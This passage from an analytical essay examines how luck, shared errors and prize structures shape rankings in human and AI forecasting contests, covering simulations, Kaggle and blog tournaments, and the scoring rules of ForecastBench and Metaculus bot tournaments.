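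Over 100 questions like this, the penalties add up to 1 point, and the total exposure has a standard deviation of 1 point. MacKay calculates that this forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows every true probability. Over 400 questions, the penalties add up to 4 points but the standard deviation is only 2, so her chance falls to 2%. If she were off by five percentage points instead of ten, it would take four times as many questions to reduce her chance to 2%.

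MacKay's figures assume that every question is a toss-up. Aldous simulated contests between two forecasters over 100 questions with true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, ten questions at each level. Each forecaster missed the true probability by a fixed amount on every question, in a random direction. The table shows how often the more accurate forecaster won.

| Error of the less accurate forecaster | Against a perfect forecaster | Against one who is off by 10 points |
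|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 73% | |
| 10 points | 87% | |
| 15 points | 95% | 78% |
| 20 points | 99% | 92% |
| 30 points | 100% | 99% |

These duels resemble sport, where the stronger side usually wins and wins more often when the gap is wide. A large field behaves differently.

### Why the hundredth-best forecaster wins

Aldous next simulated a contest in which 300 forecasters answered the same 100 questions, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate forecaster, who was off by about 10 points on every question. The few most accurate forecasters never won.

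Aldous explains the result with coin tosses. If all 100 questions are toss-ups, a perfect forecaster reports 0.5 every time and scores exactly 25. A forecaster who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects to score 26, with a standard deviation that he gives as 0.98 (the exact value is 1). She therefore beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time.

With ten such forecasters in the contest, the chance that at least one of them scores below 25 is 77%. With a hundred, it is nearly certain, and the best of them typically scores about 23.5. Entering additional perfect forecasters wouldn't help, because they would all report 0.5 and score 25.

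The same thing happens when the true probabilities vary. The best forecasters make almost the same reports and get almost the same score, so together they have little more chance of ranking first than one of them would alone. Less accurate forecasters err in many different directions, and in a big enough field some of them err toward what happened.

A rough calculation shows why the winner comes from around 100th place. In the simulated contest, a forecaster with error σ expects to trail the perfect forecaster by 100σ² points, and the standard deviation of that gap is about 8.2σ. If her luck is z standard deviations better than average, she finishes ahead by

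8.2zσ − 100σ².

Even great luck gains a forecaster almost nothing when her error σ is very small, and the penalty for error outweighs her luck when σ is large. Her lead over the perfect forecaster is largest when σ is about 0.04z, where z measures her luck. In a field of 300, the luckiest serious contender has a z of about 2.5, which gives her an error of 10 points and a lead of about 1 point. By the same approximation, more than 30 of the other 299 entrants finish ahead of the perfect forecaster on average.

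Adding questions helps only slowly, because quadrupling their number only halves the winner's most likely error. With 400 questions, that error would be about 5 points, the same as the 50th most accurate forecaster's.

The paradox depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. Aldous raised the range of errors to 5–35 points, then to 10–40 and 15–45. The most accurate entrants soon became the most likely winners, though less accurate ones still won more often than one might guess. The calculation predicts this, since nobody in the last two contests has an error below 10 points. Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities.

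Sempere and Lawsen found a similar pattern with a different score. They simulated 100 forecasters who each gave a full probability distribution for 30 numerical questions, and scored them by Metaculus's formula. The one perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some forecasters whose distributions were centred slightly off target reached it about 15% of the time. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, unskilled forecasters reached the top five more often than honest skilled ones whose errors were a quarter as large on a logarithmic scale. Some entrants who exaggerated on purpose did best in that simulation.

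How much this matters depends on what the organiser wants. In Aldous's first contest, the typical winner's errors worsened her score by 0.01 per question, compared with an average of 0.03 for the field, so ranking still weeded out most of the poor forecasters. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) shows that small errors also do little harm in betting. If two people bet against each other and stake more when they see a bigger edge, one's expected gain from the other is proportional to the difference between their squared errors. A ten-point error therefore loses a quarter as much as a twenty-point one. The paper excludes unlikely events with large consequences, where a small error in a probability can do great harm.

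### The winner's curse

An organiser who is content with a good forecaster can still be misled about how good she is. Suppose n entrants are equally skilled, each expects a total of μ, and each total also contains independent, normally distributed luck with standard deviation s. The expected total of the winner is

μ − s × m(n),

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows very slowly with n and always stays below √(2 ln n).

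The next table applies the formula to entrants who say 0.4 or 0.6 at random on 100 toss-ups, so μ is 26 and s is 1.

| Entrants | m(n) | Winner's expected total | Her expected total next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 26.0 | 26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 24.5 | 26 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 23.5 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.8 | 26 |

A perfect forecaster scores 25 here, and even the best of ten mediocre entrants will usually score better than that. The best of 100 has an average Brier score of about 0.235, although her true level is 0.26. Over 400 questions, that gap would be half as large, about 0.0125 per question. The arithmetic is the same for people, investment funds and AI systems.

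Only luck that entrants don't share counts toward s. A surprising election result that worsens everyone's score equally doesn't affect who wins or by how much. If entrants also differ in skill, part of the winner's lead reflects skill, but her score still overstates her ability on average.

Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* reports on a forecasting contest in which the best of 508 participants outscored the prediction markets. The organiser notes that 508 entries meant 508 chances to beat the markets by coincidence. If every participant had been exactly as good as the markets, with independent luck, we would still expect the best to finish about three standard deviations ahead of the markets. The organiser credited the winner with extraordinary skill as well as luck, which is plausible, but we can't tell from first place alone how much each contributed.

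### Why the top rank favours bold forecasts

Luck helps some forecasters more than others. In the toss-up contest, a bolder forecaster who randomly says 0.3 or 0.7 does worse on average than the one who randomly says 0.4 or 0.6. Her expected total is 29, but its standard deviation is twice as large. The cautious forecaster is about three times as likely to score below 24, but the bold one is about thirteen times as likely to score below 22. Either is very unlikely to score below 22, but in a very large contest somebody does, and the lower the score, the more it suggests boldness rather than accuracy.

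Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, go further and argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a surprise hit or a market crash, can be a sign of poor judgement. According to NYU Stern's summary of their work, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this is because extreme outcomes are very rare, so people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single signal predict them much more often, and so get more of them right.

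Suppose that 90 careful analysts each predict a crash in 2% of quarters, and half of those predictions are right. Ten reckless analysts each predict a crash in 40% of quarters, and 15% of those predictions are right. In any one quarter, a careful analyst has a 1% chance of correctly predicting a crash, and a reckless one has a 6% chance. Reckless analysts therefore make up a tenth of all the analysts but 40% of those with a correct call. Among analysts with at least two correct calls over three years, about three quarters are reckless, so a second correct call should lower our opinion of an analyst's judgement even though it makes her look better.

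Denrell and Fang tested the idea on interest rate and inflation forecasts that experts gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, also had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn came closest in the final period. He had predicted high inflation when the consensus was low, partly because a California jeans maker had told him that it couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before that.

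Anecdotes about single analysts are weak evidence, but Denrell and Fang also report two laboratory experiments that fit their model. In the interview, Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. This seems too strong as a general rule. In the example above, anyone who kept a list of every crash each analyst had predicted could easily tell a 50% success rate from a 15% one, so the problem arises when people count the correct predictions and forget the wrong ones.

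Even a proper score can favor the worse forecaster if the judge applies it only to questions with extreme outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster always gave the best possible prediction of a number, and another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the other forecaster. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, instead of by what happened, avoids this problem.

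### Shared errors and the record of the superforecasters

Aldous's simulations assume that forecasters' errors are independent, which he regards as the simulations' most serious departure from reality. Forecasters read the same news, so if the evidence on a question is misleading, most of them will probably be wrong in the same direction. A large field then no longer contains every possible pattern of errors.

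The assumption makes a big difference. At the opposite extreme, everyone errs in the same random direction on each question, but by different amounts. The forecaster with the smallest errors then wins if the shared errors lean away from the actual outcomes on balance, and someone with moderate errors wins if they lean toward the outcomes. By the same rough calculation as before, the most accurate of the 300 forecasters now wins about half the time, and the winner is among the 40 or so most accurate about five times in six. Aldous also tried a version in which half the forecasters always guessed too high and the other half too low. Someone near the top in accuracy usually won when the questions as a whole came out roughly as expected, but some of the biased forecasters won when they didn't.

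Real contests presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and simulations can't show where. The best evidence is how winners performed afterwards. Each year, the Good Judgment Project put its superforecasters, the top 2%, into elite teams. If their success had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back toward the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they didn't, two years in a row and across hundreds of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports some regression to the mean, but about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

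That figure is hard to reconcile with Aldous's first simulation. The top 2% of his field is six people, and by the approximation used above, no entrant has more than about a 6% chance of finishing among them. Almost no one would finish there twice in a row. So probably either the gaps in skill near the top of the Good Judgment Project were larger, relative to luck, than in that simulation, or the forecasters' errors overlapped more.

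A strong correlation between years would have been much weaker evidence. AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 across all forecasters. In Aldous's simulated field, scores from two rounds would correlate at roughly 0.8 because the worst forecasters reliably do badly, yet the winner would almost never be the best forecaster.

One problem with the 70% figure is that the project changed superforecasters' working conditions after selecting them, by putting them in teams with one another. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which the project randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work alone or in teams. The teams were more accurate in all four years. Training also improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. Some superforecasters may therefore have kept their status because better conditions made up for the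 luck they had lost. Aldous notes that his results, if they apply, strengthen the case for training, since less of the superforecasters' success would then come from selection.

Later data have the same difficulty. *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), a white paper from Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compares superforecasters with users of the company's public site. The public's errors just before a question resolved were about as large as the superforecasters' errors 30 days earlier. A group chosen purely by luck would be unlikely to show such a gap. But the white paper compares group averages, so it supports picking a top 2% much more than it supports trusting the ranking within that 2%.

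### Ranking people when luck matters

An organiser can start by publishing how uncertain the ranks are. MacKay gives a rule of thumb for two forecasters whose reports typically differ by 0.1. Over 100 questions, a gap of 0.02 between their average Brier scores is about two standard deviations, which is enough to believe that one is better. In his department's World Cup tournament, less than 0.01 separated first place from third, and he judged that he could place the leading forecasters only to within three to five ranks either way.

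A program can compute such intervals for a whole leaderboard. It draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, ranks everybody on that set, and does this a thousand times. Each entrant's interval is the range that contains her rank in 95% of the runs. The program draws each question with everyone's scores on it, instead of drawing scores separately for each entrant, to preserve the luck that entrants share. If several questions depend on the same war or election, the program should draw them as a block, or the intervals will be too narrow.

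A second remedy is to shrink each score toward the average of the field. If V is the variance of true skill and s² is the variance of luck on one question, the best estimate of an entrant's real lead over the average is her observed lead multiplied by

V/(V + s²/n).

When everyone has answered the same questions, this factor is also the expected correlation between scores in one round and the next. With AI Impacts' figure of 0.65, a forecaster who beat the average by 0.10 this year should expect to beat it by 0.065 next year.

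Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when entrants have answered different numbers of questions, because their scores are then shrunk by different factors. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 for true skill and 0.1 for luck on a single question. Someone who beats the average by 0.05 over 20 questions has an estimated real lead of 0.032. Someone who beats it by 0.04 over 200 questions has an estimated real lead of 0.038 and should rank higher. Without shrinkage, people who answered a few questions and got lucky fill the top of such a leaderboard.

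The most direct remedy is a fresh round of questions. First-round luck doesn't carry over, so a finalist's new score, on its own, is a fair measure of her ability. Choosing the best finalist brings back the winner's curse, but a smaller one: the top score among five equally skilled finalists exceeds the winner's true level by 1.16 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.51 for the top score among 100. Publishing an accurate score for the final winner requires a third set of questions.

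The shortlist also has to be long enough. In Aldous's first contest, the perfect forecaster finishes around 34th on average, so she would almost never make a shortlist of 20 but would almost always make one of 50. The second round also needs many questions, because by MacKay's figures, a forecaster who is ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one even with 100 new questions. WOMAC is an attempt to reduce the number of questions needed.

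Small second rounds give little evidence for or against lasting differences in skill. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two contests among public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nine of the 17 people in the first contest entered the second, and their results in the two had minimal correlation. But with only nine people, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.35 when there is no real relationship, so the two contests could easily have missed moderate, lasting differences in skill.

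## What entrants did in human forecasting contests

A forecast of 95% could come from someone who believed 95%, someone who believed 80% and wanted to win, or someone who was overconfident. The best evidence of deliberate misreporting therefore comes from entrants who explained what they were doing. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest gave the most detailed explanation.

### Kaggle's basketball contest

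Every March, Kaggle runs a contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. Entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams. In 2016, Kaggle scored 63 games with the log score, allowed each competitor two entries and paid the top five a total of $23,000, according to *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, a blog post by adamwlev, who competed that year.

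Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won the following year. He described his method in a Kaggle interview, excerpted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built one model of the games and another, trained on entries from 2015, of what his rivals were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and his rivals' entries 10,000 times. From the range of forecasts that were plausible under his game model, he drew many pairs of candidate entries and kept the pair that most often put him in the top five.

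Landgraf estimated that submitting his model's average forecasts would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five finish, and that the two entries he chose gave him 25%. So he plainly picked his forecasts for their chance of winning money. It is harder to say how much this helped, because the 15% is apparently for one entry, and some of the gain may come from having a second. With 442 forecasters, an average one had about a 1% chance of finishing in the top five, so most of Landgraf's advantage came from forecasting well. His victory is also weak evidence for the method, since by his own figures he was only 1.7 times as likely to reach the top five with it as without it.

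The interview supports the claim Witkowski and colleagues cite it for, that misreporting happens in practice. Monroe and colleagues cite it for a broader claim, that winners have "repeatedly" reported more extreme probabilities, which one interview can't support. Landgraf's candidate entries were also scattered around his model's average forecast, some closer to 0 or 1 and some closer to 50%, so he was looking for entries that would do well against the field, whether or not they were more extreme.

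Simulations that adamwlev ran in 2016 suggest why this might work better than plain exaggeration. He ran 700 tournaments among 900 simulated entrants who all knew the true odds. When they exaggerated by different amounts, the most honest entrant won an average of $5,057, which means coming first about half the time. The other half of the first prizes were spread among so many exaggerators that hardly any of them earned much. When the entrants instead added different amounts of random noise to their forecasts, the 88 who added the least never won anything. In a version where entrants differed in skill, the most skilled group earned the most by adding noise of about 12 percentage points, close to the 10-point error of the typical winner in Aldous's simulation.

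In 2015, another Kaggle entrant, Juho Kokkala, took a public entry called "Steal This Entry" and raised Kentucky's chance of winning to 100% in every game. Kentucky lost a game, and the log score penalizes a wrong 100% forecast so heavily that his entry could no longer win. The unaltered entry finished 42nd. If Kentucky had kept winning, Kokkala would probably have finished in the top two, according to Net Prophet's *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016), a post on a basketball prediction blog.

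How many others gambled this way is uncertain. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341 that year, told a conference that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had manually adjusted their forecasts for a few games. This is one competitor's impression, but it is what we would expect if gambling makes both very good and very bad results more likely. It doesn't show that the gamblers did better on average.

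Even a winner with a good model needs luck. The pair who won in 2014 estimated that they had roughly a 12% chance of coming first under their most optimistic assumptions, according to Inside Science. Kaggle's founder, Goldbloom (2018), acknowledged in *Hey Reddit, I'm Anthony Goldbloom, founder of Kaggle* that the tournament was not ideal for machine learning because it has so few games.

### Changes to the Kaggle rules

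By 2016, competitors were openly discussing whether to gamble. Net Prophet's *Scoring the Kaggle Contest* (2016) called the contest broken because it tested who had the best strategy for winning instead of who made the best predictions. The post proposed asking for the margin of victory in each game, so that nobody could gamble by declaring a result certain. A commenter replied that the top-heavy prizes were the real problem, and that gambling would still give a slight advantage in a contest of a million games if everyone knew the correct probabilities. Theory supports the commenter, since contests to come closest to a number also reward entrants for moving away from the crowd.

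Some of Kaggle's later changes weaken the incentive to gamble, while others strengthen it. The blogger welcomed the 2016 prizes as less top-heavy. In 2018, Kaggle cut the number of paid places from five to three and offered $50,000 in total, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by Landgraf's employer, Battelle. By 2026, the contest covered the men's and women's tournaments together and used the Brier score, according to *Kaggle Competition*, a guide for student entrants by qrytics. The extra games reduce the role of luck. But under the Brier score, a wrong forecast of certainty adds only one point before averaging, so a gamble like Kokkala's is now penalized much less if it fails. It is unclear whether Kaggle made any of these changes because of gaming.

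Landgraf entered again in 2018, with a colleague who helped him improve the optimisation. He told Battelle that he had about a 4% chance of finishing in the top three. The loss of two prize places probably explains only part of the drop from 25%.

### A blog contest with 3,300 entrants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a much larger contest on the events of 2023. Entrants gave whole-number percentages from 1 to 99 on 50 questions. In "Blind Mode", they could spend at most five minutes on each question and couldn't look at other people's predictions (jbreffle, 2024, *ACX 2023 prediction contest*). Astral Codex Ten's *stage 2 of prediction contest* reports that 3,295 people entered Blind Mode and announces prizes of $500. A later "Full Mode" let entrants use any source, including the Blind Mode answers.

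Alexander's Astral Codex Ten report, *Who Predicted 2023?*, discusses how much the winners owed to luck and skill. His readers also discussed whether anyone exaggerated on purpose, which the report does not. One reader noticed entries made up entirely of 1s and 99s. Probably nobody believed all 50 of those numbers, but some people may have misunderstood the task or filled in the form as a joke.

Gambling on every question was also a bad strategy. The same reader worked out that if the questions were coin tosses and only first place counted, an entrant should gamble on roughly log₂ P of them, where P is the number of players, and report 50% on the rest. With 3,000 players, that means gambling on about a dozen. Someone who gambles on 12 of 50 coin tosses has a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting them all right, which gives a total Brier score of 9.5. Someone who gambles on all 50 has about a 1 in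 356,000 chance of scoring that well.

A forecaster who reported 50% on every question would have scored slightly better than the average participant, and exaggeration might help to explain why. A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that "a fair number" of entrants had pulled the average down by trying to maximise their variance. Ordinary overconfidence would have the same effect, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two.

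It is also unclear whether the winners gambled. Another reader saw that the top row of a published table of scores was full of 1s and 99s and wondered whether a gambler had won. But one column seemed to have been sorted separately from the others, so the row may not have shown the winner's answers. Alexander also later found that the scoring rule could be read in two ways, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* lists different winners under the second reading.

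The later record of past winners is more informative. Five of the 15 top scorers from the 2022 contest entered again, and on average they finished in the 88th percentile. Alexander concludes that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and were also lucky. The result also suggests that these five didn't gamble recklessly, at least the second time, because people who answer only 1% or 99% usually do very badly. Each may still have gambled on a few questions, and five people who chose to return are a small and possibly unusual sample.

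Ezra Karger, an economist who had come seventh in 2022, outscored all but four of the 4,215 participants in 2023. He told Alexander that he had started from prediction market prices and the forecasts of superforecasters whose answers on the stock market and Bitcoin looked sensible. He then changed the numbers where he strongly disagreed, and on six questions his forecast ended up more than 15 percentage points from the average of those sources. He described no attempt to beat rivals. We have only his own account, but it suggests that an entrant can get close to the top of a large field by trying to be accurate.

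### Protecting a lead in York

MacKay's switch to cautious probabilities in 2010 is unusual because he recorded his reason, which was to make sure he couldn't lose. He could protect his lead this way because players in his department's World Cup tournament submitted forecasts in rounds and knew the standings.

When two players submit the same forecast, the result can't change the gap between their scores. MacKay nearly matched his closest rival's numbers, so his lead could barely change. But the switch may also have made his forecasts more accurate, though he was only trying to make them safer, because his earlier probabilities were rough estimates and bookmakers' odds are usually good forecasts. He won by 0.002 points per match, or about 0.13 points over 64 matches, so nobody can tell whether he would have won without the switch.

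The players who assigned 100% to single outcomes in later tournaments didn't explain why, but the timing suggests they were trying to catch up. They made these forecasts towards the end, when they knew how far behind they were, whereas overconfident players would have made them from the first match.

MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance. That would stop players from reacting to the standings, but they could still plan for them. Landgraf had to choose his entries without knowing any standings, so he simulated 10,000 final leaderboards.

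### Incentives on public forecasting sites

In 2020, Sempere and a co-author examined the incentives on three public forecasting sites: Good Judgment Open, Metaculus and one run by CSET, a think tank. They worked mainly from the scoring rules, so they could show that certain kinds of behaviour are rewarded, but not how many forecasters behave that way.

When forecasters choose which questions to answer, averaging their Brier scores discourages them from answering uncertain ones. Suppose a forecaster's average is 0.09 and she knows that an event has a 20% chance. Even her best forecast, 20%, has an expected score of 0.16, so answering would worsen her expected average. By the same arithmetic, she should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, which would include most of the questions worth asking.

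A developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the software for Good Judgment Open and the CSET site, commented on Sempere's post that the company's usual system scores people relative to the crowd, so skipping a question gives the same score as matching the crowd's forecast. This removes the reason to avoid hard questions, but another commenter pointed out that it gives people little reason to correct small errors on important questions. If the crowd gives a major dam a 3% chance of failing and the true figure is close to zero, correcting the forecast improves the score by only 0.0018.

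Metaculus's points system had a different weakness. Sempere and his co-author estimated that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that on many questions a forecaster gained points even if her forecast was as wrong as possible. Yet the leaders don't seem to have relied on copying. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that it typically earned about 15 points per question, while the users with the most points averaged far more. He thought nobody bothered to copy every forecast because it would be extremely boring. Metaculus has since replaced the points with scores that compare forecasters with one another, and its tournaments now divide prize money among many entrants.

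Sempere and his co-author used examples to argue that prizes can encourage forecasters to exaggerate. In one contest with a single prize, entrants forecast Biden's margin in Georgia. Most forecasts clustered around a close race, so an extreme answer offered a better chance of coming first. The Cultivate Labs developer said that he regularly worried about such incentives, and that awarding prizes partly by chance had seemed "somewhat helpful". Neither he nor Sempere reported catching anyone exaggerating.

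The developer also gave a reason to doubt that exaggeration was common. His company had found it could improve the crowd's forecast by moving it further from 50%, even when forecasters could already see the crowd's forecast. If most people had been exaggerating heavily, the forecast would more likely have needed to move toward 50%. But averaging honest forecasts tends to give a number too close to 50%, so milder exaggeration could easily have gone unnoticed.

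### Economists who gain from standing out

In 1999, Laster, Bennett and Geoum published a study of twenty years of US economic growth forecasts from surveys of professional economists. They reasoned that some employers value the publicity from a striking forecast that comes true, while others mostly want accuracy. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. As the theory predicted, they strayed further at the types of firm that would value publicity more.

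This is better evidence than an anecdote because it links the forecasts to the forecasters' incentives. But firms that want publicity may hire people who already hold unusual views, and those people could be reporting what they believe. Similarly, the correlation between forecasts and errors in the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite could also come from forecasters who honestly trust their own information too much.

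### Why many entrants don't play for rank

Working out a good strategy takes effort, and most entrants have little to gain from it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten valued his chance at the prize money at 15 cents, or about $500 divided by 3,295. Doubling his chance of winning would have earned him another 15 cents on average, plus whatever first place was worth to him in pride.

Some people understand the incentive and ignore it. Another reader said he knew some overconfidence would improve his chance of coming first but hadn't acted on it. A third had entered mainly to find out how wrong his gut answers were. In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, LaRock (2026) calls Kaggle's basketball contest "a good proving ground" and is pleased to have finished 21st out of 3,485. Entrants who value a high finish short of first have less reason to gamble on winning.

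Others would like to play strategically but can't. A commenter on Net Prophet wanted to calculate the best entry given everyone else's predictions, but admitted he would almost certainly never have the time. Landgraf needed past entries to model his rivals, and the standard optimisation software he tried first was slow and gave poor results. Entrants in Alexander's contest didn't know for sure which scoring rule he would use. One reader of Astral Codex Ten joked that the rules were probably vague to stop the kind of gaming he had been planning.

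Many casual players may not think in terms of probability at all. In *How to Win Your March Madness Bracket With Analytics‑Driven Strategies* (Kobland, 2026), Jeremy Losak, who studies how fans make betting decisions, says that choices in office basketball pools often have more to do with human nature. People in these pools pick winners instead of reporting probabilities, so the comparison with forecasting contests is loose. Some players are still strategic. One participant in the Net Prophet discussion picked Arizona to beat Kentucky in a final, although his own forecast favoured Kentucky, because he expected too many rivals to pick Kentucky.

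An honest majority helps anyone who averages the forecasts, but a gambler can still win. Suppose 3,200 people honestly report 50% on 50 coin tosses, and 100 others each gamble on 12 of the tosses at random. Each gambler has about a 2% chance of beating all the honest entrants, so there is about an 86% chance that at least one will. Real entrants disagree far more than this. The reader who worked out the coin-toss strategy thought that the honest forecasts in Alexander's contest already varied so much that gambling on purpose would add little.

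## How leaderboards for AI forecasters score, rank and pay

Many human entrants ignored rank because a small chance at a prize didn't justify the effort of working out a strategy. That reason is weaker for AI forecasters. A developer can shift all of a system's forecasts by changing a line of code, and can run many versions of the system at once. First place may also be worth more than the prize. Srinivasan and colleagues note that public leaderboards in machine learning bring prestige and money.

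The main public tests all start from something close to a proper score, but they differ in what they do with it.

| Test | Underlying score | Compared with | Questions | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier | The market price, on market questions | 500 per round | None |
| Metaculus seasonal bot tournament | Log | Other bots | 300–500 per season | $50,000 |
| Metaculus MiniBench | Log | Other bots | About 60 per round | $1,000 |
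| Metaculus model leaderboard | Log | Other models, in pairs | Most open Metaculus questions | None |

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which accepts new forecasts every two weeks, according to the Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Half of the 500 questions come from prediction markets. Software generates the other half from databases on topics such as economic statistics and armed conflicts, as the research group Epoch AI explains.

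Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so a plain Brier score would favour whoever got the easy ones. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Institute describes adjusting each score for the question's difficulty. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, finds that a market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. On these questions, an entrant's adjusted score is therefore her Brier score minus the market's, plus a constant, and it is still a proper score.

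The Institute then converts the average adjusted score into a "Brier Index", which is

100 × (1 − √score).

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who is always certain and wrong gets 0. According to the Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the conversion doesn't change the rankings. But it does change what an entrant should report to maximize her expected index. With a single question and no difficulty adjustment, the square root of the squared gap is the gap itself, so the index equals the probability she gave to the actual outcome. This is the improper rule from the die example, under which a forecaster who believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%. Averaging the squared gaps over many questions before taking the square root nearly removes the problem. With 250 independent questions that she thinks are each 70% likely, her best report is about 70.1%.

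Copying the market price is a bigger temptation. Models on the Tournament board may use the current price, which models on the Baseline board don't receive. An entrant that copied every price would score about 72.3 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters, according to the figures in *The Copier Line*. The analysis also reports that the organisers plan to retire the Baseline board.

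The superforecasters' rank is uncertain. Their overall score is the simple average of their market and database scores, so their 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 database questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer different ones. The company has an interest in the comparison, but its point is sound, because ranking humans against machines on different questions depends on the difficulty adjustment. The Institute estimates that AI will match superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

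### Metaculus's bot tournaments

The main tournament has three seasons a year, and two-week MiniBench tournaments run back to back, according to Metaculus (2026). In the spring 2026 season, each question stayed open for 90 minutes. Bots submitted forecasts automatically, and Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* does not allow a human in the loop.

Metaculus scores a bot on each question by its Peer score at closing time, which is relative to the other bots but still proper. It ranks bots by total score, counting skipped questions as zero.

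Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The last column below is calculated from Metaculus' payout rule, which squares each positive total. The calculation assumes that each bot was eligible for a prize.

| Place | Bot | Total | Average per question (95% interval) | Prize relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 5,442 | 18.9 (15.2–22.6) | 100% |
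| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 18.3 (13.5–23.0) | 95% |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 4,993 | 16.9 (12.3–21.5) | 84% |
| 4 | manticAI | 4,690 | 16.0 (11.7–20.3) | 74% |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 18.3 (11.9–24.6) | 58% |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 3,750 | 13.9 (9.2–18.6) | 47% |

Metaculus concludes that none of the top ten bots scored clearly better than the others. The fifth-placed bot had the same average score as the second but answered only about 228 questions, so the ranking partly reflects how often a bot ran without failing.

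Prizes here depend more on score than on rank. First place paid only about 6% more than second because the two totals were close. In the last quarter of 2024, by contrast, Metaculus awarded $9,658 to the winner and $4,477 to the runner-up. Under the squared rule, the winner's total must have been about 47% higher than the runner-up's.

In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions. As a team they beat the top ten bots by 1.25 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points per question.

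Metaculus also runs a leaderboard for the models themselves. It runs each model as an in-house bot with the same simple prompt, compares the bots in pairs by the difference in their log scores, and bars them from winning prizes.

Two other live tests are harder to compare with these. In FutureX, as launched in 2025, AI agents mostly had to give an answer instead of a probability, so they had little to exaggerate. Prophet Arena, which tests models on events traded in prediction markets, held a hackathon in May 2026. According to an unofficial copy of the Prophet Arena rules, teams can have up to ten members and nobody can join more than one.

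### What squaring the total rewards

Metaculus adopted the squared payout in March 2024. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains that paying in proportion to the total would have spread the money too thinly. In past tournaments, squaring would have given the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%. Sylvain compared the options on five criteria, which covered simplicity, concentration of prizes, treatment of latecomers (two criteria) and the effect of easy questions, but not whether entrants would still report honestly.

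Squaring a total makes variance valuable. If an entrant's total has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected square is

μ² + σ².

Suppose pay is proportional to the square of an entrant's score. An entrant whose score has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has an expected squared score of 10,400. For an entrant with a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 40, it is 11,204. The second entrant is the worse forecaster but earns about 8% more on average.

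Variance in an entrant's total score helps her when her share of the pool is small. Her share is her squared total divided by the sum of all entrants' squared totals, so a very good result also increases that sum. If her rivals' totals stay fixed, variance helps her until her share reaches 25% and hurts her beyond that. Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which one forecaster takes $762 of a $1,000 pool. At that share, she would do better to hedge. In spring 2026, the winner's share was at most about a sixth, so every bot was in the range where variance helps.

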